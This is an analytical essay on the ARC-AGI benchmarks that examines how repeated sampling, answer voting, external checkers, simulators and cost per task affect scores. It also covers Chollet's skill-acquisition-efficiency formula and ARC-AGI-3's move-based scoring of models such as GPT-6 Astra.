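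The overall rise appears under any reasonable metric. Between March and September the odds grew more than three-hundredfold. The number of completed games also rose. Alberto notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was the first verified frontier model to solve an ARC-AGI-3 game, and Opus 5 then completed five public games that no model had beaten. ARC Prize observed that leading models tend either to misread a game or, once they understand its mechanics, to play it about as efficiently as people. A higher average therefore largely reflects a larger share of games understood, and that share can grow gradually even when the result on each game is nearly all or nothing.

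Earlier models may already have been capable of solving these games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe software they built that has a model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this software. The same model had scored 13.33% on those games with the official harness. They measured the new score themselves, on the easier public set, and ARC Prize has not verified it. If the result is right, GPT-5.6 Sol already had much of the necessary ability but lacked a way to organise its work over a long game.

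More recent results suggest that ARC-AGI-3 separates models that the older versions cannot. In ARC Prize's results table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were within about two points of each other on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3 they scored 72.44% and 2.55%. The gap may be partly due to the harness, which ARC Prize does not name in this table, though its 99.95% for GPT-6 is in line with the Provider Adapter. The same caution applies to the newest scores, which include 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. These scores cannot be added to the table above, but they show that other companies were close behind.

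### What the models' notes reveal about mechanism

The best evidence for a new way of working comes from the notes that models write during play. Astra recorded the state of a game in its own compact shorthand. In one game with adjustable coloured parts, it wrote a plan to extend part 8 to length 3, retract part 10 to length 2 and then shorten part 8 again. It also listed the grid coordinates of the control for each operation. Opus 4.7, by contrast, could describe the effect of single keys but not how the keys worked together.

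Astra was not the first model to do this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July that Opus 5 had translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's testers had not seen from a model before. ARC Prize described an improvement in degree, writing that Astra's notes stood out for their precision and density but that it had seen similar behaviour in other models.

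In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) took the notes as vindication of his long-standing argument that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or how the system works. The notes do not show what produced Astra's moves. Testers could find out more by deleting or altering the notes mid-game and seeing whether Astra plays worse. In the Provider Adapter runs, the model also retains reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so the visible text gives an even less complete picture.

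### The trend across many tests

Measuring whether progress as a whole changed pace requires combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so a hard test can separate models that have saturated an easy one. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

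This is evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but not that o3 started the speedup. The estimated date falls five months before o1-preview and eight months before o3, although a date inferred from irregular model releases could easily be off by a few months. Scores have risen fairly steadily since then, and Astra seems to have continued that fast trend. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the whole period since September 2024.

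Other broad comparisons also show nothing like the doubling on ARC-AGI-3. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Astra scored 57 on the company Artificial Analysis's index of nine evaluations, between 49 for Claude Fable 5.1, released the same week as Astra, and 59 for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. However, an abrupt gain in one ability, such as learning by exploration, may hardly change an index that averages over many others. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 can't show whether Astra made a similar jump, because GPT-5.6 had already scored 97.5% and 92.5% on them, which left almost no room to improve.

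A reader can check whether a sudden jump in score remains under a different metric and whether it also appears on other tests. If the jump disappears when answers can earn partial credit, it probably reflects steady improvement crossing a threshold, which can still matter to users. If it remains but appears on no other test, it may be a real but narrow gain, or the result of preparation for that test. If it passes both checks, there is a good case that general progress has sped up, though neither check can show that the system works in a new way.

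## How much of a score search can buy

A system can raise its score through search, which means generating many candidate solutions and selecting among them, without getting better at any single attempt. Critics of o3's result suspected that search explained most of it. ARC puzzles suit search unusually well because a solver can test a guess against the demonstration pairs before submitting it.

### How a program searches for a rule

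The early ARC solvers searched for a program that solved each task, without using a language model. A programmer wrote a library of basic grid operations, such as mirroring the grid, recolouring a shape or separating the grid into one layer per colour. The solver combined these operations into candidate programs and ran each one on the demonstration inputs. It discarded any candidate that got a cell wrong, then ran one of the remaining programs, ideally the simplest, on the test grid.

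The table shows how five candidates would do on the invented puzzle from the background section, where the rule is to fill the gap between two matching cells in a row. The solver has access to the results for the two demonstration pairs but not for the test grid.

| Candidate program | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Test grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror the grid left to right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| In each row, fill from the first coloured cell to the last | fits | wrong | wrong |
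| Fill the gaps between red cells | fits | wrong | wrong |
| Separate the colours, fill the gaps in each layer, put the layers back together | fits | fits | right |
| The same, but only for red and green | fits | fits | wrong |

The last candidate is wrong, but it passes every check available to the solver because no demonstration contains yellow. Favouring simpler programs would usually rule it out, since limiting the rule to two colours takes an extra condition.

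The correct program here has three operations. A library of 50 operations allows 125,000 three-operation programs, which a computer can easily search. It allows about 6 million programs of four operations and 312 million of five, because each added operation multiplies the number of programs by 50. The solver will never find a rule that needs an operation the library lacks.

### The record of search on ARC-AGI-1

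A program of this kind won the first ARC contest in 2020, solving about 20% of the private tasks. Its creator wrote that it did not seem to bring AGI any closer. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, its brute-force approach set the dominant style for the next three years. The runner-up, described in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), used a library of 50 operations and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful candidates. By the end of 2023 the best contest score had reached only 30%.

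Chollet gives a higher estimate for brute-force search. In the o3 announcement he wrote that enumeration could solve "up to 50%" of the benchmark. Three months earlier, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) had given the figure as "at least 50%". Neither explains how the figure was calculated. No single program of this type came near 50% in the contests, so the figure presumably counts every task that at least one of them solved. If it is right, programs that learned nothing could together solve about half of ARC-AGI-1, and only the other half could distinguish learning from brute-force search.

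Chollet reported that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries scored 81%, but he did not explain how the ensemble chose its answers. If a task counted as solved whenever any one entry got it right, 81% is an upper limit that no working program had reached. The ensemble probably didn't rely on search alone, because the best entries of 2024 retrained a neural network on each task's demonstrations before answering. This technique, called test-time training, reached 53.5% on the private tasks.

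Greenblatt's 2024 system replaced the handmade library with GPT-4o, which wrote programs in Python. Python can express any rule, so no operation was missing, and the model proposed programs that looked plausible for the task instead of trying every combination. The system checked 2,048 programs per task against the demonstrations and scored 43%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o alone. Search doesn't account for the whole gain, because Greenblatt's prompts also differed from ARC Prize's, but the underlying model was the same. A score on this benchmark can therefore rise by 38 points without any improvement in the model.

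### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table gives this last probability for the two numbers of samples that ARC Prize used with o3-preview.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 6 | At least one success in 1,024 |
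|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 64% |
| 1% | 6% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 47% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 98% | almost 100% |

The extra attempts matter most for tasks the model solves about once in a hundred or a thousand tries. They add almost nothing on tasks it solves half the time, and nothing on tasks it never solves.

The tasks in a benchmark have very different values of *p*. With ten times as many attempts, a system can also solve tasks whose *p* is roughly ten times lower. If the values of *p* are spread fairly evenly across powers of ten, each tenfold increase in attempts raises the score by about the same number of points. Greenblatt found a relationship like this in his own results.

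In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how far repeated sampling can raise scores in mathematics and programming. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the coverage of Pythia-160M, a very small language model, rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Few people would say it had mastered more than half of those problems. On a set of programming problems, no model in the Pythia family solved any, even with 10,000 samples.

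The estimate of coverage itself needs some care. A tester who draws 10 samples and finds one correct might put *p* at 10% and calculate a 41% chance of success in five attempts. But if the tester picks five of those ten samples at random, the correct one is among them half the time. Brown and colleagues use this second method, which is free of bias. For *N* samples of which *C* are correct, it gives

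1 − (*N* − *C* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*),

where "*N* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* samples from *N*. They then average the result over all the problems.

### Picking out the right answer

Coverage is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, but the score depends on which answer the system submits, or which two on ARC. With a reliable checker, one correct attempt is enough, because the checker can identify it. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software faults and ran the software's own tests on every attempt. The share of faults it repaired rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, above the 43% that was then the best single-attempt result.

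Without a checker, most of this gain disappears. On the mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples from a small Llama model from 100 to 10,000, and coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when they chose the final answers by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model trained to grade answers, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The problem persists with newer models. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the samples from 8 to 16 raised coverage on a hard set of problems from 60% to 69%, while the accuracy of the answers chosen with a trained verifier stayed at 38%.

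Voting ignores rare successes. If a model solves a task once in a hundred tries, 1,024 samples will contain about ten correct answers, and any wrong answer that appears more often will beat them. Voting helps when the right answer is already the model's most likely one but a small number of samples might miss it. Suppose the right grid comes up 30% of the time and the wrong grids are all different. The right grid then wins outright if it appears at least twice, which has a 58% chance of happening in six samples and is practically certain in 1,024. After that, further samples change nothing, because the vote has already settled on the most likely answer.

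What a high score means therefore depends on how the system chose its answers. A checker adds outside information and can raise the score of a model that is nearly always wrong. Voting uses only the model's own output, so a score obtained by voting is closer to a measure of what the model can do.

A checker also lets a search improve on failed candidates. *ARC Prize 2025* describes refinement loops, in which a system writes a candidate, gets feedback on it and uses that to write a better one. Software of this type from the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, again with no change to the model, while the cost per task rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

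### What the extra compute bought o3

Using 172 times the compute raised o3-preview's semi-private score from 75.7% to 87.5%, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The gain looks larger when measured in failures, which fell by roughly half, from 24.3% of the tasks to 12.5%. Failures on the 400 public tasks also halved, from 17.2% to 8.5%, so the gain is unlikely to be a fluke of the 100 semi-private tasks.

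o3-preview reached most of its score with six samples. ARC Prize published no result for a single sample. Extending a straight line back from the two known scores gives about 72% for one sample, but the true figure may be lower because voting tends to gain most from the first few samples. Even so, the number of samples seems to explain the last part of o3-preview's score much better than the first 70 points or so.

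This might not hold if o3-preview had a checker that could pick rare correct answers from many attempts, but nothing published suggests that it did. ARC Prize's testers set the number of samples directly, which makes it fairly certain that the system made separate attempts and pooled them. Lambert, in Interconnects, reached the same conclusion from the price, which was about what 1,024 ordinary chains of thought would cost at OpenAI's rate for o1. He thought the system then took the most common answer, as o1 Pro, a more expensive version of OpenAI's previous model, reportedly did.

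The ARC contestant ironbar read the evidence in the same way. In the public notes *State of the art*, ironbar thought it very likely that OpenAI had trained o3 with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding chains of thought that led to good answers. The only difference ironbar saw from DeepSeek's published method for its R1 model was the column for samples in ARC Prize's table. OpenAI has not confirmed any of this in detail, and something more complicated may have happened within each attempt.

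If Lambert is right about the vote, the gain from 6 to 1,024 samples came from about 12% of tasks, where o3-preview's most common answer was already right but six samples were too few to show it. In that case, 87.5% was probably near the model's maximum, and another 172-fold increase would have added little.

A comparison with o1 also has to allow for pooling. Interconnects reproduces a list by Knoop in which o1 scored 32% and o1 Pro about 50%. o3-preview's low-compute score was 44 points higher than o1's but only about 26 points higher than o1 Pro's. The second comparison is fairer if o3-preview and o1 Pro both pooled a handful of samples. The 26-point gain is still large, although part of it may come from o3-preview's training on ARC tasks.

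The 2024 estimate that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85% implies a gain of roughly nine points for each tenfold increase in programs. At that rate, GPT-4o would have to write several million programs per task to match what o3-preview did with six samples. But comparing the number of attempts overstates o3-preview's advantage, because each of its attempts was much longer than a short program. It wrote about 335,000 tokens per task, as much text as 2,048 programs of 160 tokens each. If Greenblatt's programs were about that long, the two systems wrote similar amounts of text, with o3-preview scoring 76% and GPT-4o with a checker scoring 43%. This is only a rough match, because a token may have taken far more computation in one model than in the other.

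Extra spending does not always raise a score. In June 2025 ARC Prize tested o3-pro, a version of the released o3 that OpenAI built to reason for longer. It scored 59.3% on ARC-AGI-1 at $4.16 per task, while the ordinary o3 at high effort scored 60.8% at $0.50.

### The case that ARC rewards trial and error

Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud of Lab42, the institute that ran the ARC contests of 2022 and 2023, made the most developed argument that search undermines the o3 result. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* they claim that the benchmark can be solved by "massive trialling" of combinations of predefined operations. Their argument has four premises:

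- Every ARC task has the same structure. The solver must find the simplest combination of a small, fixed set of operations that turns the inputs into the outputs.
- The demonstration pairs allow the solver to test as many combinations as its computer can handle before it submits anything.
- o3 reached its score in this way, with a great deal of computing power.
- Most problems in the physical world and in human life offer neither ready-made operations nor free trials.

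"Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI" concludes that o3's score came from knowledge and computing resources, not intelligence, and that its method of trying many combinations of predefined operations cannot be a basis for AGI.

The premise about structure is true in one sense. People have written libraries that can express the rules of ARC tasks, and a solver always knows that it is looking for a rule that transforms grids. Pfister and Jud contrast this with problems where the hard part is deciding how to describe the situation, such as recognising that choosing a travel route means weighing money against time. But even a finite library allows too many programs to search, as the count of five-step programs shows, and o3-preview received only rows of digits, not a library. If "predefined operations" includes whatever a model learned in training, a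 person who solves a puzzle using notions of symmetry and counting is also combining predefined operations, and the premise no longer distinguishes o3 from people.

Pfister and Jud's premise that a rule is correct exactly when it reproduces every demonstration pair is nearly right. The red-and-green program in the table above is an exception, because it reproduces both pairs but fails the test. Checking candidate programs against the pairs still works well enough to make search powerful, as Greenblatt's 43% demonstrates.

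Pfister and Jud's account of what o3 did is the weakest part of their argument. They support the claim that o3 searches an enormous number of paths by quoting Chollet's announcement, but Chollet was speculating there about how o3 works. The system chose among its answers by vote, so nothing outside the model tested them against the demonstrations. The model may have tested ideas within its chain of thought, as a person would, but only on a modest scale. If writing out and testing one idea takes about 500 tokens, an attempt of 56,000 tokens has room for about 110 ideas, and six attempts for fewer than 700. A blind search through the three-step programs in the example would have to consider up to 125,000 programs. "Massive trialling" describes the 1,024-sample run better, but that run added only the last 11.8 points to the score.

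The remaining premise, about tasks outside ARC, holds for many of them. Pfister and Jud point out that pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and that a driver cannot try out ten ways of taking a bend. A simulator helps only if its makers already understand the situation. But much valuable work does come with a checker, including programming and formal mathematics. *ARC Prize 2025* states that current reasoning systems can reliably automate a field only if training data covers it well and the task provides a verifiable feedback signal. A score that depends on a checker is therefore good evidence about tasks that have one and poor evidence about other tasks. This would count heavily against Greenblatt's system as a model of general intelligence, but it counts less against o3-preview, because voting needs no checker, only answers that can be compared.

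### Chollet's defence of guided search

Chollet had addressed a version of this objection before Pfister and Jud published it. He wrote that o3's numbers were not "just the result of applying brute force compute". He supposed that a language model guides the search, in which case the system considers only a tiny fraction of the possible programs. He also equates adapting to novelty with building a new program from known pieces, so in his view search is part of that ability, not a substitute for it.

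In the formula for repeated attempts, a better guide raises *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, while more compute raises *k*, the number of attempts. When *p* is small, making it a hundred times larger has about the same effect on coverage as making a hundred times as many attempts. Brute force raises only *k*. The low-compute result is strong evidence that o3-preview had a much higher *p* than GPT-4o on these tasks, and to that extent Chollet is right that brute force does not explain the result.

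His defence is weaker on two other points. Training on ARC tasks could also have raised *p*, and he sets no limit on how much trial and error counts as adaptation. ARC Prize had been stricter in September 2024, when it argued that a system may look intelligent if it eventually gets the right answer, but not if it needs 100 guesses. It added that people see a handful of possible solutions and check those. Of the two runs, only the six-sample one is respectable by this standard, but the December announcement presented both as evidence of the same breakthrough.

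### Reporting the whole curve

When a system can use more or less compute on a task, readers can learn little about it from a single score. ARC Prize wrote of o1 in September 2024 that there is no objective way to report one number, because the score depends on the compute allowed. OpenAI had chosen how much compute o1 would use and did not tell developers the amount. By June 2025 ARC Prize had written that "naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science" and was asking for every result to state both accuracy and cost.

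A useful report would therefore give the score for several numbers of attempts, starting with one, along with the rule for choosing the final answer. It would also give coverage next to the score, so that readers can tell whether the system found few right answers or found them but failed to select them. Testers can then plot score against number of attempts for an old and a new system on the same graph. The new system gets more out of each attempt if its curve is higher at every number of attempts tested on both. If the curves coincide and the new one only extends further to the right, the higher score comes from making more attempts.

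In ARC Prize's results from June 2025, four reasoning systems that cost between $0.37 and $0.57 per task had very different scores on ARC-AGI-1.

| System | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens | $0.37 | 40% |
| o4-mini, high effort | $0.41 | 58.7% |
| o3, high effort | $0.50 | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.57 | 33.0% |

Spending can't explain these differences, since the most expensive of the four had the lowest score. Dollars are an imperfect unit, however, as ARC Prize's changing cost estimates for o3-preview showed. Token counts avoid this problem but don't reflect the size of the model. They can also overstate what a task requires. *ARC Prize 2025* mentions an ARC-AGI-1 task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

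o3-preview has scores at only two sample sizes, 6 and 1,024, both chosen by OpenAI, and no score for a single attempt. Testing o1 at the same sample sizes, with the samples pooled in the same way, would have shown how much of the December gain came from the new model. ARC Prize has published no such tests.

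## Efficiency as the mark of real adaptation

Two solvers can get the same score even if one needs two guesses and the other needs two thousand. Chollet distinguishes between them by defining intelligence as how efficiently a solver acquires skills. Nobody can compute his formula for intelligence, so ARC Prize instead measures the cost of each task and the number of moves a player makes.

### The 2019 formula

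In slightly simplified notation, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives a system's intelligence as the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

*ω* × *θ* × Σ [ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *ω* | The value the tester places on the task |
| *θ* | The level of skill that counts as solving it |
| *C*, *p*(*C*) | One possible course of training on the task, and its probability; the sum covers every course that brings the system up to *θ* |
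| *GD* | Generalisation difficulty: how much of the solution is still missing after allowing for what the system started with and what its training examples strictly required |
| *P* | Priors: how much of the solution the system had at the start |
| *E* | Experience: how much relevant new information it received during training |

Chollet measures the last three with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. If a programmer who could use the system in its starting state would need only 800 more bits to write it, the system supplied 200 bits and *P* is 0.2. *GD* is the share of the 1,000 bits the programmer would still need if they could also use the shortest program that handles every training example perfectly. *E* is the sum of the bits each new piece of training data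 could have saved, divided by 1,000.

The table compares three imaginary systems that reach the same skill on the same task.

| System | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| System prepared by its developer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The prepared system gets a sixteenth of the quick learner's rating, although it performs the task just as well. Preparation raises *P* and lowers *GD*, because it leaves little of the solution to work out.

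No algorithm can find the shortest program for every possible result, so no one can compute the formula exactly. Chollet wrote only of using a "computable approximation". Priors are the biggest obstacle in practice. He called it "generally impractical" to quantify them fully and advised comparing only systems with similar priors. A person and a language model trained on much of the web do not have similar priors.

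The formula also fits the ARC puzzles imperfectly. By Chollet's definition, a task has zero generalisation difficulty if the simplest program that handles the training examples also handles the test. The invented puzzle from the background section seems to have zero difficulty in this sense, since the simplest rule that fits both demonstrations also solves the test grid. Taken literally, the formula would give a solver almost no credit for it. The ARC-AGI-3 games fit better, because later levels add new mechanics, so a player has to revise what worked before.

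The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts such efficiency as a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet himself did not claim to have found the "one true" definition. The weaker claim, that efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence, is enough for judging a high score, because the question there is whether the system adapted to the tasks.

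His formula counts only information. It leaves out computation, time, energy and risk, which he listed as things others might add. Cost per task therefore measures something outside the 2019 definition, while the number of moves in an unfamiliar game is closer to *E*. On ARC-AGI-1, every solver gets the same few demonstration pairs for a task, so differences in score must come from something other than experience during the test.

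### The falling price of an ARC-AGI-1 task

ARC Prize made cost a required part of its results when it tested o3-preview. It called cost a "solid starting point" and left open which metric would measure efficiency best.

The table shows the cost on ARC-AGI-1 since then. The o3-preview prices are ARC Prize's revised estimates. The November 2025 figures come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post whose price for Gemini 3 Deep Think is an assumption. ARC Prize verified the 2026 result.

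| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 |
| June 2025 | o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5% | $44 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

Between o3-preview's larger run and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost fell almost 8,800-fold and the share of failed tasks fell from 12.5% to 2%. Much of the drop in cost is due to how extravagantly expensive the larger run was. Compared with o3-preview's smaller run, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 50 times cheaper and scored 22 points higher.

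Chollet's 2019 paper recommends comparing systems' efficiency at the same level of skill. Gemini 3 Pro matched o3-preview's 75% eleven months later at about 1/55 of the price. Deep Think matched o3-preview's higher score of 87.5% at about 1/100 of the price, if the presumed price is right.

Later prices are irrelevant to the criticism that OpenAI reached 87.5% with o3-preview by spending heavily, because a cheap model in 2026 does not change how an expensive one worked in 2024. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's result refutes the claim that only massive search can solve these puzzles. It cost 52 cents per puzzle, which buys about 65,000 tokens even at a tenth of the rate that ARC Prize assumed for o3-preview. That is little more than o3-preview used in one of its 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

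The low price does not prove quick learning either. A developer can pay for practice once, before the test, and then answer each puzzle cheaply. In Chollet's formula, that practice raises *P* and lowers the system's rating, but the cost per task does not include training. Practice on ARC-like puzzles may be one reason for the falling costs.

Prices are also an unreliable measure of computation, as ARC Prize's changing estimates for o3-preview show. Gemini 3 Pro looks 400 times cheaper than the smaller o3-preview run at the same score under the older estimate of $200 a task, but 55 times cheaper under the newer one. One row of ARC Prize's table appears to still use the old rate. It lists the public tasks at $167 each for six samples, but they would cost about $22 each at the newer rate of $80 per million tokens.

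A company's prices also include its profit or loss on each token. A lower price per task can result from fewer tokens, a smaller model, better hardware or a discount. Only some of these relate to how the system solves a puzzle.

Comparing model costs with human costs has similar problems, but the change since 2024 is large. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per ARC-AGI-1 task. o3-preview's smaller run cost about five times the human rate per task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about a tenth of the human rate.

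### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a level

Because players of ARC-AGI-3 gather their evidence by making moves, ARC Prize can count how much experience each one uses. Its measure is Relative Human Action Efficiency. For one level, *ARC-AGI-3* gives the formula

level score = [ min(1.15, *h* / *a*) ]²

where *a* is the number of moves the AI system made and *h* is the human baseline. A level that the system does not complete scores zero.

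On level 6 of a game called vc33, people need about 50 moves. A model that takes 50 scores 100%. One that takes 100 has an efficiency of 0.5, which is squared to give a score of 25%. Squaring increases the penalty for extra moves, since the second model would otherwise score 50%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline, here 250 moves, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

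For a model that finishes in 25 moves, the printed formula caps efficiency at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives 132%. But the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both set the maximum at 115%. The difference matters little, because extra credit on one level can only make up for weaker levels in the same game.

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, and a model matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3, takes twice as many moves as the baseline on level 4, which gives it a score of 0.25 for that level, and never completes level 5. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. Without completing level 5, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%, however few moves it made. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

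The human baseline is easier to beat than it was at launch. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it switched to the median player in April 2026 because one lucky early choice could set the old standard. The foundation estimated that this change and a higher cap on level scores together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

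This median covers only the people who completed the level. When their number is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle results, so if only two people finished, the slower one sets the baseline. But unfinished levels score zero, so most people score well below 100% on the whole test. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

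### How far exploration gets without understanding

ARC Prize's reason for counting moves became clear in the summer of 2025, when it released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 with six games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learns nothing from training and has no language model. It splits each frame into single-coloured pieces and ranks them by how much they look like buttons. It also keeps a map of every state it has seen and what each move did there. If the current state has a promising untried move, the program makes it. Otherwise it takes the shortest known route to a state that has one.

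The program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels across five eight-hour runs, without building a model of what a game is about. With a limit of 4,000 moves per game, it solved 19. On the three private games, a rival system that used GPT-4.1 to write code solved 5 levels, one fewer than a player moving at random.

A count of completed levels would therefore rank blind exploration above the language models of the time. But the program typically needed about 69,000 moves for level 6 of vc33. If that level is the same as in the released game, where people need about 50 moves, the program would score about 0.00005% on it, and the current rules would stop the program after 250 moves.

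ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) shows how efficiency affected the contest results. In the official run, where a software bug held it back, the program completed 12 levels in 278,158 moves and scored 3.64%. The GPT-4.1 system completed 5 levels but scored 8.04%, because it used only 11,890 moves.

The foundation conceded that some preview games were "too friendly to random search". For the full benchmark, it required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. This check does not rule out a program that remembers where it has been, which explores much better than a random player. The scoring formula is the main protection against that kind of search.

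### Astra's moves

Before launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than machines in the number of actions they used. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, running at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter setup, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" by this measure.

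Finishing a game in half the moves of a successful human player is much better evidence of adaptation than a high completion rate, because a system that blunders through until something works cannot do it. The benchmark score also understates such a lead, because a system stops earning extra credit soon after it overtakes the baseline.

People had little reason to save moves, though. ARC Prize paid its testers $5 for each game they completed, however many moves they took, and trying a key is often quicker than thinking about what it does. OpenAI states that models are not told how they will be scored either, but a model can think at length before each move without getting impatient. Some of Astra's lead may therefore come from thinking more before each move than people did. It would be fairer to compare Astra with people rewarded for using few moves.

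### Search that the score does not count

ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, and does not count reasoning, tool calls or moves in a simulation. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed this out when the benchmark appeared, and warned that people and machines "aren't measured on the same scale".

A system can use this freedom to search internally. Suppose a model makes a few real moves and then writes an accurate simulator of vc33. It could run the same blind exploration as Rudakov and colleagues' program inside the simulator, find a 50-move route after 69,000 simulated moves, and play only that route in the real game. The score would rise from practically zero to 100%, although the search would be no more intelligent.

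Researchers have already built systems like this, including software by Zeng and colleagues that has a model write each game's rules as a program. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier system that writes a Python simulator, simplifies it and plans in it before making real moves. With GPT-5.5, the system solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. The same model scored 0.43% on the harder hidden games in ARC Prize's official test, which gave it no such software.

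*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that maintaining a simulator takes reasoning time, memory and tool calls, and that planning in an inaccurate one can mislead the system. Maintaining the simulator and planning in it don't count as moves, but errors in it can make the system waste real ones.

The measure can still be defended on Chollet's terms. His formula counts information, and a system has to learn the rules from a few real moves before it can simulate them correctly. This learning is arguably the adaptation the test is meant to measure, and the search that follows is planning. People also plan in their heads without using up moves. In many real situations, such as driving or surgery, a wrong action does far more harm than taking a long time to think.

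That defence does not support everything ARC Prize claims for the measure. *ARC-AGI-3* describes action efficiency as "subsuming" data, time, compute and risk in a single number. The number captures data and, to some extent, risk, but not compute, because a system can take fewer actions by computing more.

It is unclear how much of this happened in Astra's official runs. ARC Prize gave it no tools, so any simulation had to take place in its own reasoning or behind OpenAI's interface. Astra can evidently search in this way when it has tools. In a separate test with *PRO-LONG* (2026), software that lets a model run code and consult a full log of the game, it wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate solvers for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and a program that compared its predictions with what it saw.

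Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter setup with reasoning effort set to "none" and 98.6% at maximum, which is some evidence that it did not depend on long deliberation. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a model can also reason in its visible replies, and the "none" run cost more than any other.

### The price of Astra's run and of a human tester

Astra's maximum-effort run cost $17,332 for 55 hidden games, or about $315 per game. The cost rose at each lower reasoning effort setting, reaching $23,457 at "none". A likely reason is that a model that thinks harder needs fewer turns, and each turn costs money. With o3-preview, by contrast, a higher score cost far more. Whatever Astra's total computation, its score did not come from choosing a more expensive setting.

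The human testers were much cheaper than Astra. According to ARC Prize, they earned $115 for a 90-minute session in which they attempted about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each success. Astra completed nearly every game, while people completed 145 of 342 attempts in ARC Prize's records for the public games. At that rate, each game a person completed cost about $35 in pay, roughly a ninth of what Astra cost. People would probably fail more often on the hidden games, which would narrow the gap.

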